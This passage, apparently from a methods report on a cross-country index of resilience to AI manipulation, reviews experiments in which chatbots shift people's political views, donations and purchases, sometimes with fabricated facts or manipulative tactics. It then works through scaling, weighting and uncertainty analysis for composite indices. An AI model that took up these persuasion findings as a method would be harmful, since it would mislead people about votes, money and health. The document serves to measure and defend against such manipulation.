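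These comparisons are unsuitable for either index because they combine all three groups, including the third of participants who only read cards. Suppose 30% of people in country E donate after reading cards and 35% after talking to the AI, while in country F the figures are 10% and 20%. The AI raises the donation rate by 5 percentage points in E and 10 in F, but combining the groups gives rates of 33% and 17%, which makes E look twice as easy to persuade. A compiler needs the difference between the card and AI groups in each country. Akbulut and colleagues calculated it only for the three countries together, but they aim to release the data, which would let others calculate it for each.

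Even then, differences in the materials would complicate the comparison. Indians discussed Indian policies, such as a reform of farm subsidies. Their safer investment fund offered a gain of about 12% in a good year, compared with 8% for Britons and Americans. In the policy task, Indians could donate from a bonus of ₹180, or about $2, and Americans from a bonus of $3.

The difference between the countries may also reflect who took part. Akbulut and colleagues recruited through crowd-working platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay. Indian crowd workers are probably younger, more urban and better educated than most Indians, and probably differ more from the general population than crowd workers in the UK do. Some may also treat a request to sign or donate as part of the job. The study can't show how much of the difference, if any, this explains, because it had no random sample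 of the population to compare with the crowd workers. Researchers could find out by giving the same test to both kinds of sample in one country.

### Voters in the US, Canada and Poland

Before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, Lin and colleagues had voters talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two main candidates. Voters rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100. The researchers ran a similar experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. The table shows the difference in responses between people who talked to opposing chatbots, so the effect of a single chatbot was roughly half as large. For Canada and Poland, it includes only people who talked to the standard version of the chatbot.

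| Vote | People | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | 2.9 points |
| Canadian federal election | 766 | 10.0 points |
| Polish president | 523 | 9.9 points |
| Psychedelics in Massachusetts (people without strong views) | 193 | 22.7 points |

The subject of the conversation may matter more than the country. In the first three rows, Canadians and Poles moved about three times as far as Americans, but Americans in one state moved much further on psychedelics than Canadians or Poles did on their elections. By late 2024 most Americans had firm opinions of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. In Canada and Poland, one of the two candidates in each experiment, Mark Carney and Karol Nawrocki, had never run for national office before.

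The experiments also can't rule out a noticeable difference in how easily Canadians and Poles are persuaded. The measured effects in the two countries are almost identical, but the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points either way.

The chatbot's instructions also mattered. When Lin and colleagues told it to avoid facts and evidence, the gap shrank to 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. A compiler who let each national team write its own instructions could mistake the effect of different instructions for a difference between countries.

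A more recent study, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), asked people in the US and the UK to imagine that a campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them about an issue. It measured how acceptable they found this, which may help predict whether people would stay in such a conversation. It did not measure how much the conversation would persuade them.

### Whether any group is protected

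A country might do well on a persuasion test because many of its people are hard to persuade, perhaps because they are well informed. One large set of experiments on AI persuasion seems at first to show who these resistant people are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, people discussed one of ten British policy issues with an AI or a human, without being told which. The AI shifted their views by about 14 points out of 100, compared with a chat on a neutral subject. It beat randomly chosen laypeople by 8.2 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6.

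In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

Hackenburg and colleagues also divided people in the first two experiments into 49 groups, based on 14 characteristics such as demographics and politics. The AI was significantly more persuasive than human persuaders in 45 of the groups. This implies that the AI persuaded people in all 45, unless the human persuaders pushed people the other way.

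The results measure the AI's lead over humans, so they do not show which groups are harder for an AI to persuade. Suppose the AI moves older people by 6 points and younger people by 14, while humans move them by 1 and 9. The AI leads by 5 points in both groups, although older people are much harder to persuade. In the actual results, the AI's lead was 5.4 points among people who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew little. This could be because knowledge protects people against AI, or because well-informed people respond better to a human than others do. The four groups without a significant lead aren't necessarily protected. They may have been too small for the lead to show up, or the AI may have persuaded them as well as the humans did.

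An analyst could find out who is protected by comparing the AI with the neutral chat within each group. Hackenburg and colleagues had such a control group and have published their data. But the answer would apply only to English speakers who signed up for online studies, so a compiler could not use it to judge whether well-informed Albanians resist persuasion better than well-informed Finns.

### How many people each country needs

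Suppose a compiler wants an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the effects in two countries. Each effect is the difference between two group averages, so the comparison involves four averages, each with its own sampling error. The size of that error depends on the residual spread, which is how much people's final answers vary after allowing for what they said at the start. If the residual spread is 18 points, the number of people needed in each group is:

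**n = [2 × (1.96 + 0.84) × 18 ÷ 3]² ≈ 1,130**

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a persuaded group and a neutral group, the compiler needs about 2,260 people per country. For thirty countries, that is about 68,000, nearly seven times as many as in the whole DeepMind study. A third group for honest persuasion would bring the total to about 102,000.

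The 18-point residual spread is an assumption. The standard errors in Lin's experiments imply a spread of about 10.5 points in the US, 18 in Canada and 19 in Poland. With a spread of 10.5 points, the compiler would need about 385 people per group, and with 19 points about 1,260. Subjects on which people have firm opinions can therefore be tested with fewer people, but there is also less persuasion to measure.

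The sample size depends even more on how small a difference the compiler wants to detect. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 410 people per group, but detecting 1.5 points would take more than 4,500. A full ranking of thirty countries involves 435 pairs, and about 22 of those pairs would differ significantly by chance even if all thirty countries were equally susceptible. Keeping the risk of even one such false difference below 5% would take about 3,200 people per group. It is cheaper to sort countries into a few broad bands and publish each country's margin of error, which is about 1.5 points with 1,130 people per group.

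Ranking countries by their follow-up results would cost too much. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* reports that about a third of the shift in Lin's American experiment remained weeks later. If the effect shrinks to a third in every country, a 3-point difference between two countries becomes 1 point, and detecting it takes nine times as many people. The compiler would also have to replace dropouts, who made up 16% of participants in the American experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues found an even larger decline over a longer period, with the AI's effect falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A compiler should use the follow-up to estimate how much persuasion lasts on average across all the countries.

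### The same issue or a local one

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a 2025 analysis of seven studies in which the choice of model, the format of the conversation and the topic accounted for most of the variation in results. An index compiler can easily keep the format the same across countries, but keeping the topic the same is harder.

If participants in every country discuss the same claim, some will already know the arguments better than others. Germans have long argued about nuclear power, for example, but a claim about it may be new to many people in Albania. If participants in each country discuss a local issue instead, as in the DeepMind study, the compiler can't tell whether differences in persuasion come from the people or the issues.

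Testing more people does not solve this problem. Suppose that effects vary between issues with a standard deviation of 3 points. If participants in two countries each discuss a single issue, and it is a different one in each country, the choice of issue alone adds a standard error of about 4.2 points to the difference between the countries. Even with a million participants, that is larger than the 3-point difference the compiler wants to detect. With ten issues in each country, this standard error falls to about 1.3 points.

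The best solution is probably to base the ranking on ten or more checkable claims about subjects not in dispute in any of the countries, with one claim assigned to each person at random. The compiler can then add a few local claims, chosen after a trial so that people in each country start with similar levels of belief, knowledge and interest. If a country does well on the common claims and badly on the local ones, its score may not hold for the subjects a manipulator would choose.

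### The chatbot's language

If a chatbot argues well in English but poorly in Albanian, Albanians will seem more resistant to persuasion than they are. Having the model work in English and translating the conversation is unlikely to help. *CulturALL* (2026) tested models on tasks tied to local culture in 14 languages, and translating the prompts into English lowered accuracy from about 44% to 36%. Even a fluent model may behave differently in different languages. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), the tone of models' advice varied across 12 languages, and the amount of variation differed between models.

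In Hackenburg's results, the average number of factual claims per conversation closely predicted how persuasive each type of persuader was. Unrestricted AI made about 37 claims. When it was limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A compiler should therefore count the chatbot's claims and words in each language. If it makes 37 claims to a Briton and 20 to an Albanian, she should limit it to 20 in both languages. She should also have native speakers judge the quality of its arguments without knowing how much each participant's views changed.

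Studies should also count how often the model refuses to persuade, because if it refuses more often in one language, people who speak that language will seem harder to persuade. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the chatbots agreed to argue for the assigned side in every conversation, but they may not always agree to make false claims or to argue in other languages.

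How researchers introduce the chatbot can also matter. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models…*, told 403 American adults that the same model was either American or Chinese. The label made no clear difference to how much their opinions changed, but people may react differently elsewhere, such as in Taiwan. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model persuades less when people think it is politically biased. The safest choice is to use the same neutral introduction everywhere and name no company or country.

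### A frozen model or the latest one

Like video clips, chatbots go out of date, but replacing one means that new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. An index compiler can't assume that models are interchangeable. In Lin's Canadian experiment, the effects of three models did not differ significantly, but the margins of error on those differences were about 6 points either way, too wide to rule out a change large enough to reorder a ranking.

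The remedy is again an overlap, in which some people in each new edition talk to the old model and the rest talk to the new one. Doing this in every country would double the cost, so the compiler might do it in five or six. She should include countries whose languages have few speakers, because a new model may have improved much more in Albanian than in English, and an adjustment based on British results would then be wrong for Albania. The old model should be one whose weights she can download and store, since companies can change or withdraw the models they host.

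### The ethics of manipulating participants

In a test of this kind, researchers try to give tens of thousands of people false beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues limited the harm by inventing the funds, supplements and non-profits that asked for donations. Afterwards, they explained the deception in a video and a text, and participants had to take a quiz to show they had understood. An internal ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the work.

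Researchers sometimes also hide that the chatbot is trying to persuade. According to the supplement to Lin's paper, the researchers told Americans that the AI was neutral, then explained in the debriefing that it had instructions to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025), however, reported that participants in Lin's experiments knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

This deception may be unnecessary. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot got about 61% of people to choose a sponsored product. When the researchers labelled those products and told people that some would be promoted, the share fell to 55.5%, which could be due to chance. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference. A compiler could therefore tell everyone in advance that the chatbot may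 argue for one side and say false things. She might measure slightly less persuasion, but people would know what they were agreeing to.

It is harder to decide when to correct a false claim. If researchers wait until the follow-up, people spend weeks believing something false, and those who drop out may never hear the truth. Correcting the claim the same day means the follow-up measures only what is left after the correction, but this is the only defensible rule for claims that could affect someone's health, money or vote. Same-day correction also lets researchers measure recovery, so a compiler could publish how much of the shift a correction removes in each country. Costello and colleagues showed that a correction can reverse the effect, and after the debriefing in the shopping experiment, people could revise their decision to keep the product or take cash.

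She should avoid live elections. If a foreign government paid for the index, having chatbots argue about candidates with thousands of voters would look very much like interference, even if half the chatbots supported each side.

The transcripts are also a risk. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example conversations, partly because the rest often contain personal data. Records that show which arguments worked on whom could also help someone train a more persuasive model. An index covering thirty countries would produce such records in many languages, including some for which manipulators now have little data. The compiler should publish the scores but keep the conversations private.

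Simulated participants are not a good substitute for real people, though they would avoid many of these problems. Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini talk to language models playing the participants. When told to use manipulative tactics, Gemini did so in 64.5% of its replies, more than twice the rate with real people. Simulations can help a compiler find faults in the chatbot before anyone talks to it, but she still needs real people to measure a country's susceptibility.

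## Scaling, weighting and combining the indicators

These tests give a compiler a persuasion effect in points, a d′ for video and another for speech, and the percentage of adults who check payment requests. She may also have some older proxies, such as a press freedom rating. To get one score per country, she has to put these measures on a common scale, weight them and choose a formula to combine them. These steps can move a country ten places in the ranking, even though they add no new information about it.

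### Putting indicators on one scale

Most compilers use one of two formulas. Min-max scaling places each country between the lowest and the highest value in the data:

**scaled score = 100 × (value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)**

A z-score gives the distance from the average in standard deviations:

**z = (value − average) ÷ standard deviation**

Min-max scaling works well only if the best and worst countries are sensible end points, because one odd figure can distort everyone's score. For example, Denmark, with 85% enrolment in tertiary education, would score 44 out of 100 because Greece's 167% sets the top of the scale. Without Greece, it would score 60. Z-scores depend less on a single country, but they work well only if the average and the typical spread are good yardsticks, and a very unusual result still counts for a lot. The OECD notes that compilers can correct this when they combine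 the scores, for example by leaving out the best and worst indicator scores.

The Media Literacy Index 2026 uses z-scores. The Open Society Institute – Sofia does not give the exact conversion, but the printed figures fit multiplying the z-score by 20, adding 50 and limiting the result to the range 0 to 100. The 47 countries in the expanded index average 459 points in PISA reading, with a standard deviation of 45. Denmark's 489 points are 0.67 standard deviations above the average, so it scores 50 + 13 = 63. Min-max scaling would have given it 84.

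The cut-off matters for Turkey, which is about three standard deviations below the average on both press freedom ratings. Without the cut-off, Turkey would get roughly −8 and −13 on these ratings instead of zero on both, and its overall score would fall from 30 to about 26.

Both formulas also assume that each extra raw point is worth the same, so going from 350 to 400 in reading counts as much as going from 450 to 500. And both measure a country against the others in the data, so if people everywhere became equally easier to deceive, every z-score would stay the same. Reusing the average and standard deviation from the first edition fixes this, because a general decline then shows up as lower scores.

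### Weights as exchange rates

The usual way to combine scaled scores is the weighted arithmetic mean, where *s* is a country's score on an indicator, *w* is the indicator's weight and the weights add up to 1:

**arithmetic mean = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …**

The weights in this formula work as exchange rates between indicators, though people tend to read them as statements of importance. A one-point gain on an indicator weighted 10% offsets a two-point loss on one weighted 5%, however high or low the country already scores, so a very bad result can always be offset by better results on other indicators.

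The rates are easier to judge in the original units. Belgium scores 12 for e-participation and Ukraine scores 80. If Belgium caught up, its overall score would rise by 68 × 0.05 = 3.4 points. Each PISA reading point adds about 0.13 points to the overall score, so Belgium would have to raise its reading score by about 25 points, or more than a year of schooling, for the same gain. A complete set of government consultation pages therefore counts about as much in the index as an extra year of school for every pupil, which few readers would guess from the weights table.

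The weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

**geometric mean = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × s₃^w₃ × …**

With a geometric mean, how much a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another depends on the country's current scores. Raising a score from 10 to 20 helps as much as raising it from 40 to 80, because both double it, so a country gains most per point by improving its lowest score. Using this formula means assuming that strengths only partly make up for weaknesses.

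The best-known dispute about how much one indicator should offset another concerns the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) computes from life expectancy, education and income. In 2010 the UNDP switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean. Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, defended the change for the office that produces the index. They argued that people need a basic level of each capability to benefit from the others, since schooling is of little use to someone who is starving.

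The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, worked out what the new formula implied. Income enters the index as a logarithm, with a floor of $163 per person a year, and life expectancy has a floor of 20 years. The income that offsets one year of life is then:

**income × ln(income ÷ 163) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)**

In an invented country with an income of $326 and a life expectancy of 50, a year of life is worth about $7.50. In one with an income of $32,600 and a life expectancy of 80, it is worth about $2,900. Income is 100 times as high in the second country, but a year of life is worth over 380 times as much.

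Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, estimated that the index implied a value for an extra year of life of $0.51 in Zimbabwe, where income was barely above the index's minimum, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwean incomes by 52 cents a year and shortened lives by a year would have raised the country's score. The index's switch to the geometric mean lowered the implied value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

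Francisco Rodríguez, the UNDP office's head of research, had already answered this kind of criticism in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He wrote that the HDI measures capabilities, not welfare, so it is a mistake to read its trade-offs as the value of anything. In his view, they show only that extra income adds very little to people's capabilities in rich countries. Ravallion (2010) replied in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* that a trade-off is simply the ratio of two weights. He argued that the UNDP had changed the formula because it disliked the old trade-offs, so it could hardly call the new ones irrelevant. He proposed another formula, named after the economist Satya Chakravarty, that also limits how far strengths make up for weaknesses.

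According to *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, the Chakravarty indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings.

Ravallion's argument is more convincing when people use an index to choose policies. A government that wants a higher score will look for the easiest way to raise it, whether the compilers say the index measures welfare, capabilities or predictors of media literacy. A compiler should therefore publish the exchange rates between indicators in raw units and consider whether she would defend them publicly.

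### What a zero does

In a geometric mean, a single zero makes the whole score zero. Turkey has 0 for media freedom, 54 for education, 31 for trust and 61 for e-participation. The published method gives:

**0.40 × 0 + 0.45 × 54 + 0.10 × 31 + 0.05 × 61 = 30.45**

The geometric mean of the same four scores is 0 because one of them is 0, so nothing Turkey does in its schools can raise it. Rescaling the scores to start above zero fixes this, but the result then depends on the starting value.

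| Scale for the pillar scores | Turkey, arithmetic mean | Turkey, geometric mean | Turkey's place by geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 30 | 0 | Last |
| 1 to 100 | 31 | 10 | Level with Kosovo at the bottom |
| 10 to 100 | 37 | 28 | Level with Georgia, above Albania, North Macedonia and Kosovo |

With a geometric mean, multiplying an indicator by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged, which Klugman and Kovacevic count as an advantage. But moving the zero point does change the ranking, as the table shows. They accept that the choice of minimum matters and treat the HDI's lower bounds as subsistence levels, below which they would not expect a society to survive.

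A zero in the Media Literacy Index marks a result at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average of 47 mostly European countries, not a complete lack of media literacy. Luxembourg would also score zero if a compiler multiplied the eight indicators together instead of the four pillars, because its enrolment figure is misleadingly low. These scores are therefore unsuitable for a geometric mean. A d′ of 0 would be more suitable, because it means that people cannot tell real from fake at all.

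A compiler can also subtract a penalty so that an average doesn't hide one grave failing. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) gives 135 countries a score out of 100 for how they govern AI, then reduces a country's final score if there is credible evidence that its government uses AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. The size of such a penalty is a matter of judgement, but anyone can see and dispute it.

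Sometimes there is a known formula for combining indicators. For example, multiplying exposure by susceptibility gives the shift in a population's beliefs. If the data cover only the earlier countries A (more exposed) and B (more susceptible), min-max scaling gives each country 100 on one indicator and 0 on the other, so an equally weighted average scores both at 50. Multiplying the raw figures shows that beliefs shift more than three times as far in A. A raw value of zero on either indicator makes the product zero, which is correct here because manipulation that reaches nobody changes no beliefs. The formula requires no choice of weights, provided that both figures describe the same kind of encounter.

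### Ways to choose the weights

No such formula exists for combining press freedom and schooling, so the compiler has to choose the weights. Equal weights are the simplest choice. They are easy to explain and hard to manipulate, and they suit a subject on which nobody knows which factor matters more. But the OECD warns that they can disguise a lack of evidence. Their effect also depends on how the compiler groups the indicators. If the education pillar has four indicators and the trust pillar has one, weighting indicators equally makes education count four times as much as trust, while weighting pillars equally makes them count the same. Including two indicators that measure nearly the same thing also gives it double weight.

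Another option is to ask experts to set the weights. In a budget allocation, each expert distributes 100 tokens among the indicators, giving more to those that matter more. The compiler can then say whose judgement the weights express and publish how far the experts disagreed. The OECD recommends this for at most ten or twelve indicators, because people find it hard to compare more. It works best for a national index where there is an agreed policy to guide the experts. Experts from different countries may have no common basis for choosing weights, and most will think they are rating importance when they are deciding how much of a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another.

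Principal components analysis derives the weights from the data. It finds the combination of indicators along which countries differ most and gives high weights to indicators that rise and fall together. This removes personal opinion from the weighting and condenses many overlapping statistics well. But a correlation between indicators does not show whether any of them protects people from manipulation. The OECD notes that the method gives little weight to indicators that do not move with the rest. This would be a serious fault in an index of resilience to AI, because if the results of a persuasion test turned out to be unrelated to schooling and press freedom, the only direct measurement in the index would count for little. The weights are also hard to explain, and the OECD eventually replaced the method with a simpler one in its index of product market regulation.

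The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each country the weights most favourable to it, then compares its score with the highest that any country would get with those weights. This allows for differences in national priorities, and a government cannot complain that the weights were unfair to it. But without limits on the weights, a country can get a perfect score just by leading on one indicator. In the Media Literacy Index, Ukraine could do this by putting all its weight on e-participation, and Greece by putting all its weight on tertiary enrolment. Setting a minimum and a maximum for each weight prevents this, but someone then has to choose the limits.

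Expert weights with published reasons are probably the best choice for most compilers, and equal weights are a useful comparison. The OECD accepts that there is no objective method and asks compilers to state their aims and make the whole process transparent.

### Reweighting the Media Literacy Index

The published weights put Belgium 12th of 41 countries with 60 points and Ukraine 29th with 38. Suppose a compiler gives each of the four pillars 25% and leaves the weights within each pillar as they are. The media freedom score is then the average of two ratings. In the education pillar, reading keeps 30/45 of the weight and the other three indicators get 5/45 each. For Belgium, that gives:

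**(30 × 59 + 5 × 64 + 5 × 59 + 5 × 55) ÷ 45 = 59.1**

The table shows how many points each pillar adds to the total under the two sets of weights.

| Pillar | Belgium's score | Ukraine's score | Published weight | Belgium | Ukraine | Equal weight | Belgium | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media freedom | 68.0 | 29.5 | 40% | 27.2 | 11.8 | 25% | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| Education | 59.1 | 38.2 | 45% | 26.6 | 17.2 | 25% | 14.8 | 9.6 |
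| Trust | 52.0 | 46.0 | 10% | 5.2 | 4.6 | 25% | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| E-participation | 12.0 | 80.0 | 5% | 0.6 | 4.0 | 25% | 3.0 | 20.0 |
| **Total** | | | | **59.6** | **37.6** | | **47.8** | **48.4** |

Belgium goes from leading Ukraine by 22 points to trailing it by less than one. Belgium still does better on three of the four pillars, but Ukraine's advantage in e-participation is now worth 17 points instead of 3.4. Belgium drops to 22nd place and Ukraine rises to 19th, with the Czech Republic and Croatia between them. Denmark, Finland, Norway, Ireland and the Netherlands still take the first five places because they do well on everything.

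E-participation is a weak proxy, so this result does not justify equal weights. Under equal weights, catching up with Ukraine on e-participation would raise Belgium's score as much as gaining about 229 points in PISA reading, which is more than the 174 points between the best and worst countries in the data. But equal weights for pillars are a common choice, and a compiler who adopted them here because they seemed neutral would have made Belgium and Ukraine look equally resilient. If an indicator is too weak to deserve a quarter of the weight, it may be better to drop it.

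The OECD describes a third family of methods, which compare countries in pairs and ignore the size of the differences. Belgium beats Ukraine on pillars that hold 95% of the total weight under the published weights and 75% under equal weights, so it stays ahead either way. In these methods the weights do express importance, because a large lead on one indicator cannot make up for a loss on another. But a trust score of 52 against 46 counts as a full win, even though survey error could easily explain the difference. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of countries.

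### Nominal weight and actual influence

An indicator's weight, even if carefully chosen, may not determine how closely the ranking follows that indicator. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) illustrates this with a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights.

Suppose first that the three are unrelated, but that publications have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 7, while teaching and administration each have a variance of 1. The squared correlation with the overall rating is then 0.78 for publications and 0.016 for each of the other two. The rating is almost entirely a publication count, because people hardly differ on anything else.

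The dean can correct this by converting everything to z-scores. But suppose teaching and administration are correlated at 0.7. The squared correlation with the overall rating is then 0.66 for each of these two and only 0.23 for publications. Although the weights are still equal, the ratings follow teaching much more closely than publications, because a good teacher tends to collect points for administration as well.

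Paruolo and colleagues measure this influence with the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

**correlation ratio = variance of the expected index score, given the indicator ÷ variance of the index score**

When countries are grouped by their score on one indicator, the ratio is close to 1 if the groups' average index scores differ widely and countries within each group have similar index scores. It is 0 if every group has the same average. A ratio of 0.8 means that holding the indicator fixed would remove, on average, 80% of the variance in the index. When the relationship between the indicator and the index is a straight line, the ratio equals the squared correlation, but it can also capture curved relationships.

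Paruolo and colleagues applied this to six published indices. In the 2009 HDI, the weights ranged from 11% for school enrolment to 33% for income, yet all four indicators had ratios of about 0.8. The indicators were so strongly correlated that each ranked countries in nearly the same order, and the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, the pillars on the use of resources and on a sustainable world each had a weight of two-sevenths, but fixing the first would have removed roughly two-thirds of the variance in the index, and fixing the second less than a tenth. This happened because some of the pillars were negatively correlated.

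Such a mismatch may be impossible to correct by changing the weights. Paruolo and colleagues calculated which weights would give each indicator its declared importance, and most of the indices they tried needed some negative weights. With a negative weight on schooling, for example, better schooling would lower a country's score, and a compiler could hardly publish such an index.

The squared correlation is easy to calculate for the Media Literacy Index from the printed pillar scores of the 41 European countries. The last column of the table uses an older measure from psychology, the effective weight, which splits the variance of the total scores among the pillars. A pillar's effective weight is its assigned weight multiplied by the covariance between its scores and the total scores, divided by the variance of the total scores.

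| Pillar | Nominal weight | Squared correlation with total score | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media freedom | 40% | 0.83 | 42% |
| Education | 45% | 0.82 | 44% |
| Trust | 10% | 0.68 | 11% |
| E-participation | 5% | 0.24 | 3% |

The two measures seem to give conflicting results for trust. By squared correlation, trust has over 80% as much influence as education, with less than a quarter as much weight. Its effective weight, however, is almost exactly what the compilers intended. The results differ because countries with high trust also tend to have free media and good schools. A country's trust score therefore predicts its total fairly well, even though trust supplies few of the points.

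Paruolo and colleagues prefer the correlation ratio, partly because an effective weight can be negative and its calculation assumes linear relationships. But the correlation ratio can mislead readers who take an indicator's "influence" to mean how much the ranking would change without it. If trust were removed from the Media Literacy Index and the other weights were scaled up, Estonia would lead and Iceland would fall from 14th to about 21st. No other country would move more than five places. A compiler should publish both the correlation ratio, which shows how closely the ranking follows each indicator, and the effective weight, which shows how much each indicator contributes to the scores.

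Media freedom, education and trust are highly correlated across countries, so any reasonable weights for these three will produce a similar ranking. The correlations may come from a shared cause, such as national wealth, so they are not evidence that the ranking reflects resistance to manipulation.

### Keeping the scores apart

The Council of Europe's RESIST method never combines its scores for context, institutions and practice, which avoids disputes over how to weight them. It gives each a separate mark from 1 to 5 in five policy areas: education, media, youth participation, culture, and media and information literacy.

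The context score starts from statistics such as PISA results. Analysts turn each one into a z-score, usually against the EU average, and then into a mark. A result within half a standard deviation of the average gets 3, and one at least 1.5 standard deviations above it gets 5. For the institutions, national authorities answer a list of yes-or-no questions, and the share of yes answers determines the mark. Civil society groups also answer yes or no, and the mark depends on how many of them say yes.

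Suppose a ministry answers yes to four of five questions about digital citizenship in the curriculum. That is 80%, which earns a score of 5. If only 30% of civil society groups say they see such teaching in practice, their score is 3. The average would be 4, which the method labels "strong". RESIST instead reports the two-point gap, which suggests that the policy has not reached many classrooms.

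The same marking rule can be applied roughly to the pillars of the Media Literacy Index, using the average of its 47 countries instead of the EU average.

| Country | Media freedom | Education | Trust | E-participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Ukraine | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Turkey | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Separate marks avoid the need to rank Belgium against Ukraine. Turkey's lack of press freedom isn't hidden by an average, and it doesn't override the country's other results. A donor can see at once that Ukraine and Turkey need different help. The broad marks also discourage people from reading meaning into tiny differences, although a small difference near a boundary can still change a mark. Belgium gets 3 for education with 59.1 points and would get 4 with 60.

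RESIST still contains weights, because analysts take plain averages within each of the three kinds of evidence. In the context score for education, public spending counts for a third because it is an indicator by itself, while the average PISA score counts for a ninth because it is one of three statistics in another indicator. The Council of Europe gives no reason for treating a country's education budget as three times as important as what its pupils have learned. The same mark also means different things for different kinds of evidence. A 4 for context means that a country does better than most of the EU, while a 4 for institutions means that over half of the listed arrangements exist. A gap between the two marks is therefore a reason to ask questions, but its size isn't a measurement.

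The larger drawback is that RESIST is likely to attract less attention. Alkire writes in *Measures of Human Development* that institutions have created international indices to attract policymakers' attention, expose poor performance and encourage change. Klugman and Kovacevic name the HDI's simplicity as a main reason for its success, and quote the *New York Times* as saying that no other measure had successfully challenged the focus on economic growth. The Council of Europe rules out using RESIST for naming and shaming, which removes much of the pressure on countries to improve. With fifteen marks per country, RESIST is also unlikely to make headlines.

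A profile is also harder to use. Without an overall score, a donor who can fund only three of ten candidate countries will weigh the marks in her head, where nobody can check the weights. She can avoid this by writing down a rule first, such as starting with countries that score 1 or 2 for both media freedom and education. That rule would select Ukraine from the table above and leave out Turkey, and anyone who disagreed could say why.

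A compiler who wants people to read the profile may have to leave the total out. The Media Literacy Index in effect publishes both, since its annex prints every scaled score, but the witness who cited the index to the Canadian committee mentioned only the top three countries.

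## Testing how much the ranking depends on the method

A country's rank in an index depends partly on the compilers' choices of indicators, scaling, weights and formula. Most of these choices have several defensible options, and in the Media Literacy Index, switching to equal weights was enough to eliminate Belgium's 22-point lead over Ukraine. Statisticians first use uncertainty analysis to measure how far scores and ranks move when the choices change, then sensitivity analysis to find which choices cause the movement. The standard reference is a 2005 article by Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*.

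### Recalculating the ranking thousands of times

An uncertainty analysis follows the same steps for any index:

1. The compiler lists every debatable choice, such as the weights, the way of filling gaps in the data, and whether to add or multiply the scores.
2. For each choice, she writes down the alternatives she could defend in public and how likely a draw should be to pick each one.
3. A computer draws one alternative for every choice at random, which gives one complete method.
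4. It recalculates all the scores and ranks with that method.
5. It repeats the draw several thousand times.
6. The compiler reports each country's median rank and the interval that contains the middle 90% of its ranks.

This is a Monte Carlo simulation, which relies on random draws. A few thousand draws are plenty. If a country comes first in 5% of all possible methods, a simulation with 5,000 draws will typically estimate that share to within 0.3 percentage points.

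If a country's interval runs from 12th to 20th, 90% of the methods drawn ranked it in that range. Although this looks like the margin of error in an opinion poll, it does not mean the country's true resilience ranking is 90% likely to be between 12th and 20th, because every method drawn could share the same fault. The interval also depends on which alternatives the compiler allowed.

Whether Denmark or Finland usually ranks higher in the Media Literacy Index depends on the range of weights tested. They have the same media freedom score. Denmark is 6 points ahead on trust and 13 ahead on e-participation, while Finland is about 3 points ahead on education. If every possible set of pillar weights is equally likely, Denmark beats Finland in about 93% of draws. If education can vary only between 35% and 55%, trust between 5% and 15%, and e-participation between 0% and 10%, with the rest going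 to media freedom, Denmark wins only about 38% of draws. Drawing from all possible weights gives e-participation a quarter of the weight on average, which few people would defend for so weak a proxy.

### Which statements about the top countries survive

The table recalculates the top of the Media Literacy Index 2026 from the scaled scores in its annex. It uses the published weights, equal weights for the four pillars, and weights that a compiler who thought schooling mattered most might choose. The weights within each pillar stay the same. The last row corrects an error in the annex, which lists New Zealand's PISA results for the Netherlands.

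| Country | Published weights (media freedom 40%, education 45%, trust 10%, e-participation 5%) | Equal weights (25% each) | More weight on education (25%, 60%, 10%, 5%) | Range of places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 71.05 (1st) | 72.86 (4th) | 71.27 (1st) | 1–4 |
| Netherlands | 71.00 (2nd) | 72.26 (5th) | 69.81 (2nd) | 2–5 |
| Finland | 70.70 (3rd) | 73.06 (2nd) | 69.53 (3rd) | 2–3 |
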